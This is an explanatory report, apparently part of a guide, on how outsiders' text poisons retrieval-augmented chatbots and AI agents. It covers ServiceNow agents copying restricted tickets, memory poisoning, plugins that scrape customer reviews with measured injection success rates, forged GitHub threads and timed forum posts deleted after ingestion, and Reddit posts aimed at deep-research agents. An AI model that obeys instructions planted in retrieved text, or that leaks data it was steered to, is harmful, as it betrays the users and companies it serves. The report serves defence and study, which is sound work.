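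Both PipeLeak and SalesBleed involved agents that read records live. Neither has a public report of real attacks, apart from the OECD's doubtful entry, which also covers PipeLeak. The companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in them. Capsule, for example, announced its two findings alongside its commercial launch and $7 million in funding, as Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reported. The vendors' fixes confirm that the flaws existed, but the details of PipeLeak, such as the lack of a limit on how many records an attacker could steal, come largely from Capsule's own account.

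### A ticket that gained an administrator's access

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT problems and other requests. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a test in which a user with few permissions obtained the contents of a ticket that the system barred them from reading.

Aaron Costello ran the test with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. He set up a user who could create tickets but not see other people's. This user opened a ticket with instructions in its description, and an administrator then asked an agent to process it. That agent's job was only to read and summarise tickets, so it used a second agent that could edit records. Together they copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

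The attack worked because ServiceNow's agents normally have the permissions of the person who starts the task, not the person who wrote the text. In other tests, Costello used planted text to make a user an administrator and to email records out of the system. Tallowby's assistant could have the same problem if it searched confidential files for staff and also read tickets from strangers.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation (the section on threat models returns to this judgement). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Costello agreed the cause was "expected behavior" under certain default settings rather than a bug in the AI, but still called the discovery alarming. These views are compatible because the intended design let a ticket's author use an administrator's access.

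Three default settings made the attack possible. The underlying model supported agents finding one another, and ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into one team and made each visible to the others. Costello recommended splitting agents into small teams and requiring a person to approve any action that changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, but companies can follow both recommendations without it.

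The attacker in this test had an account, so the test isn't direct evidence about anonymous strangers. But if a company lets customers open tickets, an outsider has the one permission the attack required at the start. The agent read the ticket live, and AppOmni reported no real attacks.

Tickets can also reach programmers' tools. At the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Zenity used manipulated tickets in Jira, a system for tracking software work, to extract API keys, the credentials programs use to identify themselves. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the attack went through Cursor, a coding assistant connected to Jira. This was also a demonstration of live reading.

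### Saved conversations and assistant memory

Some companies may also want to save their assistant's conversations, since a good answer to one customer could help the next. This makes the chat window another free-text field. If a customer types a false claim about backups and ingestion collects the transcript, the claim enters the store.

Saving only the conversations that customers rate highly wouldn't keep an attacker's text out, because attackers can rate their own conversations highly. A rating can measure whether an honest customer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence that the text is true.

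Saved conversations can also multiply a false claim that came from somewhere else. In the earlier example, the assistant repeated a forum post's claim about backups to 60 customers in a month. If Tallowby saved every conversation, its store would gain 60 more copies of the claim, in the assistant's own words. Deleting the forum post would not remove these copies. The assistant could also retrieve several copies for one question, which would make the false answer more likely.

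Attacks through ratings appear to be undocumented. The closest published work on saved conversations is about long-term memory, in which an assistant keeps facts and preferences from one session to use in later ones. The memory may be in a vector database or an ordinary file. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that personal assistants with such memory handle both sensitive information and untrusted text.

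*When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, demonstrates the problem on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for developing AI applications. In a proof of concept on this real platform, Unit 42 used indirect prompt injection to plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory.

In 2026, the security company Forcepoint published a simpler demonstration, Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*. In its scenario, a travel assistant opens a web page about bad weather. The page contains text, invisible to human readers, that names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A program extracts all the page's text, including the hidden part, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user asks what to do about a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the fake company. Faizan lists support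 tickets among the other possible sources of planted text.

The demonstration is a short program with no language model or vector database. It searches the page for a few fixed phrases, including the one that opens the planted sentence. It saves the text that follows in a file and later retrieves it by keyword. The same person wrote both the planted text and the rule that saves it, so the attack was bound to succeed. The program shows how the attack works, but it isn't evidence that a real assistant would save the text.

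Faizan describes the example as "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". That description fits the program much better than "Working Exploits, Not Theory", the heading Forcepoint's marketing page uses for the same research.

The program also includes a defence that scores each memory before the assistant uses it. A memory gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and another 25 for each group of suspicious words it contains, and the assistant doesn't rely on any memory that scores 50 or more. The planted claim scores 100. But "support" is one of the suspicious words, so at Tallowby every unconfirmed memory containing it would reach 50, even if it was true. Faizan's other suggestions would probably work better there, such as recording where each memory came from and asking the user to decide when a new memory contradicts an old one.

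TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* provides stronger evidence from commercial products, reporting that memory poisoning has already worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The damage depends partly on who shares the memory. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, a planted item misleads only that user, but a saved conversation in Tallowby's common store could mislead any customer.

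Outside research, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to steer the recommendations of AI assistants. These figures count attempts, whether or not the assistant changed its advice, and Microsoft said several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. Freely available tools made the technique easy to use. The companies apparently wanted favourable recommendations, which an attacker can get without stealing any data.

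## Customer reviews and comments on the organisation's own website

Tallowby publishes customer reviews on its own website, on the same pages as the product descriptions its staff wrote. Suppose it adds a chatbot to the site to answer questions about its products. The easiest way to set this up is to give the chatbot's software the site's address and let it collect everything there. The software then collects the reviews along with the descriptions, and the chatbot answers later customers partly from what earlier customers wrote.

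The loop is easy to miss because whoever sets up the chatbot enters a single source, the company's own domain. Anyone who can post a review can add text to that domain, though it is natural to think of it all as the company's own. The attacker can also check the result, since both the reviews and the chatbot are public.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya and colleagues, November 2025), a study of chatbot plugins, measured how common this loop is. These plugins are ready-made software that connects a website to a language model, so the site's owner doesn't have to program a chatbot.

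### Plugins that collect the whole page

The researchers examined 17 plugins. In a public archive of web pages, they found more than 10,000 sites using them in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The sites included shops, local governments, universities and international airports. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that many of these chatbots do customer service.

Kaya and colleagues installed each plugin on a test site filled with product pages from popular shops. Most plugins use a scraper, a loader that collects text from web pages. In 15 of the 17 plugins, the scraper collected third-party text such as reviews along with the site's own text and did not distinguish between the two. Many plugins also repeat the collection on a schedule, so a new review can enter the data store without anyone at the company taking any action.

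Most of the plugins use RAG, usually with a vector database run by Pinecone or OpenAI. Some copy a whole document into the prompt instead, and the second most widely used plugin can copy the page the visitor has open. Because that option needs no vector database, a planted review could take effect as soon as the site published it, but only for visitors who opened that page.

### Thirteen shops out of 100

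To find out whether real shops were exposed, the researchers picked 100 e-commerce sites at random from those with a working chatbot built on the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments from users, and 36 displayed them on their product pages.

Planting test reviews on real shops' websites would have been unethical, so the researchers used existing reviews. They asked each of the 36 chatbots questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen answered with specific details from the reviews. A model is unlikely to produce such details by chance, so this is strong evidence that the review text had reached it.

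The failures are much weaker evidence that the other 23 chatbots were safe. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several refused to discuss individual customers, even though they may have had the reviews in their data stores. The audit also tested only reviews and comments on product pages. Outsiders' text can reach a company's site in other ways, including guest blog posts, social media feeds and support threads, so 13% probably underestimates the share of shops that feed such text to their chatbots.

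A sample of 100 also leaves a wide margin of error. Finding 13 exposed sites out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21% by the Wilson method. If the same rate held for all of the around 1,100 e-commerce sites in the study's data, between about 85 and 230 would be exposed. It may well not hold, because every site in the sample used the same plugin.

For a company that already displays reviews, the more useful figure is 13 out of 36, or 36%. The range is wider still, from 22% to 52%, but even 22% is too high for the company to assume that its chatbot doesn't read its reviews.

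Exposure doesn't mean an attack would succeed. The reviews in the audit had passed whatever checks the shops made before publishing them, and a moderator might reject a review that contains instructions for a chatbot. A review that makes a false claim about a product would be harder to catch, because it looks like any other review.

### Message roles

A plugin sends the model a list of messages, each labelled with a role that shows where the text came from. The system message holds the website's instructions, user messages hold the visitor's questions, assistant messages hold the chatbot's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of other programs, such as a search. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, now reserves the system role for OpenAI's own messages and gives the website's instructions a separate developer role, ranked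 just below it.

Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank them in the order system, developer, user, tool. They start with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and go down the list. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that the instructions in role i allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

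The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Suppose Tallowby's instructions forbid the chatbot from recommending other companies' software, and a review in a tool message contains an instruction to recommend a rival. The two instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the one in the review. If Tallowby never mentioned other companies, there would be no conflict, and this rule alone would allow the model to follow the review's instruction. The *Model Spec* is stricter. It gives tool messages no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked message says otherwise.

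Both rules depend on the plugin labelling the text correctly. Kaya and colleagues found that only one of the 15 plugins put retrieved text in the tool role. The last column below totals their counts of the websites using each plugin in April 2025.

| Role given to retrieved text | Plugins | Websites using those plugins |
|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | about 12,900 |
| Assistant | 4 | about 2,800 |
| User | 3 | about 1,100 |
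| Tool | 1 | about 560 |

The seven plugins that used the system role ran on nearly three quarters of the chatbot sites, though some of those sites may not have had scraping turned on. Where scraping was on, an instruction in a review had the same authority as one from the site's owner. It might have had more, because under the *Model Spec* a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank, unless the application marks the later text as quoted or untrusted.

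The model makers advise against this design. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to put third-party content only in tool results and never in system prompts. Kaya and colleagues warned the makers of the two most widely used plugins about planted reviews, but neither had acted by publication. The section on threat models covers what such choices suggest about awareness.

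### An experiment with a planted comment

The researchers then tested how much the role matters. They built a copy of a typical plugin and filled its data store with 35 product pages from Nalgene, a water bottle company, split into chunks of 600 tokens (roughly 450 words). One page contained a planted comment that began with the product's name and then told the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a rival brand, and show the results.

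The simulated customer had no part in the attack and only asked about the product. The attack counted as successful only if the chatbot searched for the rival brand and included the resulting links in its answer.

Besides the model, the researchers varied where the plugin put the retrieved text, how strict the website's instructions were, and whether tags marked the beginning and end of the retrieved text. They ran each combination ten times. The table gives the number of successes out of ten with the least strict instructions and no tags.

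| Model | Text added to the system prompt | Text in a tool message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |

Across all the models, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time when the plugin added the text to the system prompt, 31% in the user role, 15% in the assistant role and 13% in the tool role. Few models were close to the 40% average for the system prompt, because most either always ignored the comment or nearly always followed it. Those that followed it were mostly newer and more capable. Kaya and colleagues suggest that these models are better at following instructions in a system prompt, including instructions that shouldn't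 be there.

If they are right, better models could make it more dangerous to add retrieved text to the system prompt this way. At least three of the seven plugins that used the system role did this, and the most widely used plugin of all probably did too. Together these four ran on about two thirds of the sites.

Stricter instructions, which told the chatbot to stick to its job, lowered the attack's success by only 20–40%. Even with these instructions and the tool role, about 5–10% of attempts succeeded. The researchers based their test instructions on those of real chatbots, which they obtained through a separate flaw in eight plugins that let visitors forge earlier messages in a conversation. Forged messages affect only the visitor's own conversation, whereas one review can reach everyone who asks about the product.

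The effect of tags depended on the model. With stricter instructions and the tool role, tags reduced the average success rate of attacks on the OpenAI models from 6% to zero, but successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from three out of ten to seven. Ten runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from that rise or to treat a zero as proof of safety. An attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail every run in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

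The experiment mostly tests the generation condition, since retrieval was almost certain when the comment opened with the name of the product the customer asked about. The results also don't show the worst an attacker could do. The researchers picked the best of five wordings for their main tests, but in smaller tests a blunt command was sometimes about four times as effective.

They also tested only planted instructions. Message roles determine which instructions the model should follow, so even a correctly labelled tool message gives little protection against a false statement, such as the claim about Tallowby's backups.

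The possible damage depends on what the chatbot can do. In April 2025, the researchers found that only 144 of the roughly 7,600 sites using the most popular plugin had chatbots with tools turned on. The plugin had introduced tools only that February. Most of the chatbots could do no more than give a bad answer, but 42 of the 144 used tools that the sites' owners had defined themselves, for example to track orders. When the researchers repeated their experiments with explicit rules against hijacking added to the tool instructions, the attacks' success fell by 40–75%.

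### Newer models

The newest of the 11 models came out in the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The exact success rates are therefore out of date, but a plugin that mislabels text can undermine a newer model in the same way.

Later training has made models better at respecting roles. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between roles, using another model to invent new attacks during training. On average across 16 benchmarks, GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94% of tests, up from 84% before the training. Against people who adapted their attacks to its replies, the rate rose from 64% to 88%.

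ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* reports that about 0.1% of single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in a benchmark for agents, and that the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. ZenML is a software vendor summarising Anthropic's figures, and the benchmark is too different from the water-bottle test for a direct comparison. The rise still matters because someone who plants a review can question the public chatbot to see whether it worked, then try again. Each attempt needs a new or edited review, and often a wait for the next scrape, so 100 attempts on one shop would be slow and fairly conspicuous.

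Correct labelling has limits too. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes attacks in which text inside a tool result imitates the format of a user message, so the model gives it the user's authority. Anthropic recommends storing third-party text as a value in JSON, a structured data format, which makes it harder for the text to pass as anything else. A plugin can do this only if it can identify which text came from a third party, and the 15 plugins discarded that information when they scraped the page.

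### Missing logs

Suppose a Tallowby customer complains that the chatbot recommended a rival. With 13 of the 15 plugins, the owner's dashboard would show the customer's question and the chatbot's answer but not the retrieved text that led to it. The owner would have to search the reviews by hand to find the cause.

For five of those 13 plugins, the retrieved text did appear in the model provider's logs. But site owners would have to know to look there, and many are small teams or individuals who chose a plugin to avoid such work.

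Checking visitors' messages for attacks wouldn't help either. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence inspecting only what the user types cannot detect instructions in a retrieved document. In the water-bottle test, the customer's question was ordinary.

### Separating reviews from the shop's own text

Kaya and colleagues built a prototype called UGCBuster (UGC stands for user-generated content) to keep outsiders' text out of the retrieval system's data store. It relies on the structure of web pages. A page's code is a tree of nested containers, and a shop usually puts all its reviews in the same few containers on every product page.

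UGCBuster works in four steps:

1. It groups the text on a site by its position in the tree.
2. A language model looks for signs of user-generated content in each group, such as usernames, dates, or questions followed by answers.
3. The program finds the largest container that the flagged pieces share and merges any overlaps.
4. It produces a list of these containers, with sample text and a confidence score for each, so that the site's owner can tell the scraper to skip them.

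The researchers checked the results by hand on three pages from each of ten real shops, some of which had irregular or outdated code. UGCBuster found the right containers every time and wrongly flagged one other container. It cost about $0.05 per page. A shop with thousands of products might need to check only a few pages, since its product pages probably share one template.

This is a promising result from a small test. The shops' existing reviews were presumably not written to fool the detector. Because the detector uses a language model to read untrusted text, an attacker might plant a review written to look like part of the product description. The list of containers could also go out of date when the shop redesigns its pages. Tallowby's engineers know where their own template puts reviews, so they could exclude that container without a detector. UGCBuster is more useful to plugin makers,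 who handle thousands of sites they didn't build.

If reviews are left out, a chatbot may be unable to answer customers who reasonably ask whether other buyers had trouble with a product. Kaya and colleagues also suggest having a person check the flagged text, or keeping it in the data store with stricter formatting. In either case, they recommend putting retrieved text in the tool role.

Some systems have to read reviews. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that summarises reviews for shoppers. An attacker could plant instructions in a review to promote one product or discredit another. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a shopping agent that reads product pages, including their reviews, while deciding what to buy. The agent reads the pages live, without a vector database, but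 a planted review could still lead it to spend the customer's money on the wrong product.

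## Community forums, issue trackers and wikis

Users often describe a fault and its fix before anyone updates the manual, so software companies have good reason to feed their assistants public discussions as well as official documentation. Ask Astro, an open-source chatbot, uses both to answer questions about Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs, and related tools from the company Astronomer. Ask Astro is also a reference implementation, meant as a working example for other developers to copy, so its weaknesses may reappear in other systems.

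The security company Trail of Bits (2024), in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, reported four flaws in the chatbot, two of which involve text that outsiders write. Ingestion reads six kinds of source:

| Source | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Official documentation for Airflow and three Astronomer tools | The projects themselves |
| Astronomer's blog | Astronomer |
| Documentation from OpenLineage, a related open-source project | The project itself |
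| Code in the Astronomer Registry, a library of add-ons | Users who submit add-ons |
| Issues in Airflow's repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Airflow threads on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers | Anyone with an account there |

An issue is a public bug report or change request, with comments underneath. Three of the six sources accept text from the public, and Trail of Bits found that Ask Astro gave that text as much authority as the official documentation. The only exception was that ingestion skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below. An attacker can get an answer past this filter with one upvote from a second account, once that account has earned the right to vote.

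The chatbot also rewords each question in two other ways, reranks the results and has a model remove irrelevant documents, but none of these steps checks whether a document is true.

### A thread that disappears after ingestion

Trail of Bits rated one flaw in Ask Astro as high severity: it had no process for removing forum threads from its vector database after they were deleted from the forum. An attacker could use several accounts to post a question and answers that agree with one another shortly before an ingestion run, wait for Ask Astro to copy the thread, and then delete it. The forum's moderators would no longer see the thread, but the copy would stay in the database.

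If Tallowby's ingestion job starts at 2:00 every morning, someone could post a false thread about backups at 1:45 and remove it at 2:30. Most customers and staff would be asleep for the 45 minutes it was up, but the assistant could repeat it for months. An engineer who later investigated a bad answer would find nothing on the forum to explain it.

The attacker needs to know the ingestion schedule. Ask Astro's ingestion code is public, but an outsider could probably work out a private schedule too, by posting a harmless invented detail and asking the assistant about it every hour until the detail appears in an answer.

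This flaw is easy to create by accident. A job that collects only what is new since its previous run won't detect deleted posts. To detect them, the job has to store an identifier with every chunk, check which posts still exist, and remove the chunks whose posts are gone. Edits can cause the same problem if the job adds the corrected version of a post without removing the old one, because the assistant may then retrieve either version.

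Trail of Bits recommended passing every update and deletion on to the store promptly, but warned that this isn't enough. Forum moderators have their own goals and may see no reason to remove a polite but wrong answer, so the company also recommended that people regularly review the store itself and record what they change. It attributed the flaw mainly to Ask Astro being an example project, which wouldn't normally include the moderation a business needs. That is fair to Astronomer, but a team that copies the example has to notice that this moderation is missing.

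### A comment that forges a whole thread

The other flaw involved GitHub issues. Ask Astro downloaded each issue and joined it with its comments into one document, using a simple template that put the title, date, author and status before the text. Only the layout showed where one issue ended and the next began, so an attacker could write a comment that imitated the template. The comment would look like a separate issue in the prompt, with whatever authors, dates and replies the attacker had chosen, though readers on GitHub would just see an odd comment from a stranger.

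A second bug made the forgery more useful, because an attacker could delete a maintainer's real correction and put a forged one in its place. Before storing an issue, a clean-up step removed standard text that GitHub users leave in their posts by deleting everything between an opening phrase and a closing phrase. But it searched for the last appearance of the closing phrase instead of the next one. If a thread contained the standard text, a later commenter could repeat the closing phrase and make the clean-up delete all the comments in between.

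Developers who want to favour official answers often look for the vendor's username or email address. An attacker can get past that check with a forged author name if the system reads names from the document's text. Author names that GitHub supplies separately from the text are safer, as long as the loader keeps them separate (see the section on loaders and chunking).

| Flaw | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|
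| Deleted threads stay in the store | High | Trail of Bits recommended passing on deletions and reviewing the store |
| A comment can forge an issue thread | Low | A change to Ask Astro's code fixed it |
| A crafted question can retrieve private documents from a shared database | Medium | A change to the database's client library fixed it |
| A crafted question can run up computing costs | Low | Trail of Bits recommended limits on requests |

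Forging an official answer ranks far below posting and deleting a thread, probably because the forged comment stays on a public page, where someone may notice it. But an attacker who combined the two flaws could delete the comment after ingestion, so the low rating makes sense only if the store also handles deletions.

### Front-running and split-view poisoning

Trail of Bits compared these flaws to two attacks on training data that *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes. In front-running poisoning, the attacker adds text just before a scheduled copy, so the copy includes the text even if someone soon removes it from the source. In split-view poisoning, the content at a web address changes after someone has chosen that address for a collection, so anyone who downloads it later gets different content.

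In a split-view attack, someone buys expired domains that appear in a training set's published list of image addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. A RAG system is open to a similar attack if an engineer reads and approves a wiki page in March, a stranger rewrites it in April, and the next ingestion run collects the new version.

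Trail of Bits also classed the forged GitHub thread as split-view poisoning, but it fits the definition loosely. The loader turns the page into something different from what a person sees, while the page itself doesn't change over time. Carlini and colleagues proposed storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. This defence would catch the rewritten wiki page but not a loader that misreads an unchanged one.

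Hash checks also flag harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online after five years, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hash checks would constantly flag ordinary edits on a forum or wiki, where people are supposed to edit the text, so they are better suited to approved pages that rarely change.

For front-running, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular one:

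predicted time = start of this copy + (time it reached the article last time − start of the last copy)

If the program reached an article five hours into its last run, it will probably do so again. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. In Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get a false edit into the copy for 6.5% of articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and reached 25.3% for one.

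The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried the attack on a large scale. An attacker who targets only a few articles is less likely to be blocked and can try again when the site is next copied.

Any company that loads a copy of Wikipedia into its store, as Lewis and colleagues did, inherits this problem. Forums are easier targets in one respect, because the attacker has little need to predict when a page will be copied. A job that copies a forum every night gives the attacker a new chance each day, and reading one forum takes far less time than copying Wikipedia.

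Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, a false edit would miss the copy about 1 − 2.5/24 = 90% of the time. Tallowby could similarly start its job at a random time of day. A thread that stays up for 45 minutes would have a 45/1,440 = 3% chance of being there when the job runs. But an attacker who posted it every day for 30 days would have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.97³⁰) of succeeding at least once, unless a moderator noticed first. Holding new text back before admitting it is a stronger defence (see the section on ranking the sources).

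### One comment that reaches many questions

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attacker wrote separate texts for each question. An attacker could save work by adding text to a page that already turns up for many questions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, first released May 2026) named this attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

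Deep-research agents search the web many times for one request and write a report that cites what they found. The researchers gave 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o mini. The questions covered 11 topics, such as how to cancel an internet service or where to find good Mexican food near Austin. Questions on the same topic asked for much the same thing in different words.

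For each page, the attacker wants to know its recurrence within a topic:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / questions in the topic group

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions in a group. Every agent retrieved at least one recurring page of user-generated content in 10 or more of the 11 groups. The paper's introduction gives 48% as the highest recurrence, but its later counts exceed that. For example, OmniThink retrieved the same video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners.

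User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of it came from Reddit. These shares probably overstate what a typical user would see, because the researchers deliberately chose topics where people rely on community advice. But they also leave out some pages that the public can write to, because the count covered only eight large platforms. The agents cited at least one page outside those platforms, on the internet provider Xfinity's customer forum.

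Among commercial agents, the same platforms supplied 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's agent. Agents don't cite everything they read, so OpenAI's agent may have retrieved more of these pages than it cited.

### What 13 added words did

The researchers' software intercepted the search results and, whenever an agent retrieved a chosen page, added a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. The researchers didn't post anything on the web. In the main tests, the agents received only the search engine's extract of about 25 words from each page, because Reddit blocks them from downloading whole threads. The added sentence therefore made up about a third of what they saw from that page.

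The paper's headline result is that the reports mentioned the invented product 38–51% of the time when the agent retrieved the altered page. The figure is not a share of all reports. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) interprets it the same way, and the detailed results confirm this.

Let E mean that the agent received the altered text, and M that its report mentioned the product. The earlier formula for planted texts then becomes

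Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E]

Accidental matches don't affect it here, because no report mentioned the invented product unless the agent had received the altered text. These are the results when the researchers altered one page per topic:

| Agent | Pr[E] | Pr[M given E] | Pr[M] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

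For Co-STORM, the share of reports affected was 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. One altered page thus affected between about a fifth and more than a third of reports. Altering three pages per topic raised the share to 33–46%, mostly because the agents were more likely to come across at least one of them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main obstacle is getting the page retrieved. That is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. The conclusion is less convincing for mentions, because for all three agents the probability of a mention after retrieval was lower than the probability of retrieval.

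The topic also made a large difference. Once an agent had received the text, it mentioned an invented roadside assistance company in 45–100% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The figures for single topics are rough because most groups had only 11 questions.

When an agent can read a whole thread, the added text is a smaller share of what it reads. In a separate test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads that were typically 1,000 words long. The added text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but they still mentioned the product in 30–53% of the reports for which they had received that text. The end of the thread is also the worst place for an attacker to add text, since an agent may cut off a long page before reaching it.

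GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may be harder to persuade, although the *DenialRAG* results suggest the improvement could be modest.

### Companies that already post for chatbots

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some companies sell them as injections for muscle growth or anti-ageing. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI answers. Members can now discuss these products only in weekly threads.

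The posts don't look like advertisements. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs reports that a typical one opens with a broad question that many people have opinions about, and brand names then appear in the replies. Some accounts have long, ordinary histories, and some belong to real people whom the companies pay. One moderator worried about punishing honest members by mistake. All this comes from the moderators. It is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots' answers but weak evidence that they succeed, because moderators can see what people post but not how it affects those answers.

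After hearing about the ban, Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation with 460 questions about supplements, adding text that recommended an invented compound. Co-STORM received the text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 of those reports (46.5%), or one report in ten overall. The 46.5% is close to the 50.6% in the main test. The overall success rate fell because the questions were more varied, so the agent retrieved the altered pages less often.

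The simulations also leave out moderation, which a real comment has to survive long enough for a search engine to find it. Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), and votes help decide which comments appear at the top of a thread. But moderation can fail. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which nobody exposed for more than a decade.

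A test with real posts gives better evidence on this step. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used ordinary accounts to publish articles about a concept they had made up. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI search services cited these articles. This was an easy test, because nothing else on the web mentioned the concept. Of the 22 publishing sites the researchers examined, 15 made it fairly easy to register and post, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible delay.

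The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues found that, on topics with little competition, an article on a site that the AI services often cited appeared in answers sooner than articles on rarely cited sites. In the best case, a rarely cited site needed 20 posts to appear. A blog on the researchers' own site was still uncited after a week, even with 40 posts.

They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour. The attempt cost little, but one purchase isn't enough to tell how often such services succeed.

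### From live search to an indexed store

The agents and services in these tests search the live web, so the results don't carry over directly to a company's vector database. On the live web, a search engine has to index the page containing a planted comment and rank it above competing pages. Tallowby has already chosen its forum as a source, so every post enters the database on the next run and competes only with the company's other chunks, which could make retrieval more likely.

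Chunking makes the attack harder, however. In the WARP tests, the added sentence was included with any extract from the page, so the page's popularity helped it reach the agent. In a vector database, a new comment on a popular thread may become its own chunk, which would then have to match the customer's question by itself. OmniThink is the closest of the three agents to such a system, because it splits pages into pieces and keeps those most similar to each part of its report, and it was also the hardest to influence. When it retrieved whole threads with added text, it mentioned the product in 30% of its reports.

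A live agent stops finding a deleted comment once the search engine updates its index, but a store that doesn't check for deletions keeps its copy.

Ask Astro automatically copied GitHub comments and Stack Overflow answers into its store, which gave attackers easy access to some of its documents. Zhang and colleagues call the poisoning of RAG stores largely a theoretical threat because attackers rarely have such access. That may be true of a store that holds only internal manuals.

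### Defences against planted comments

One of several defences Zhang and colleagues examined was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. This failed because the attack changes the report so little. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, altered reports scored 0.86–0.89 against the clean report for the same question. Clean reports for different questions on the same topic scored only 0.72–0.80 against each other.

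Another defence measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It can catch attacks that use strings of odd words. But the planted sentences were more fluent than real posts, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would remove genuine comments first. Even when the filter was reversed to remove the most predictable text, the best of three methods scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

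A language model could instead read each retrieved text and judge whether someone had planted it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. They did not estimate how many planted texts the model would catch. The extra calls would matter less for a vector database, because the system could check each post once, at ingestion, instead of every time it retrieves the post.

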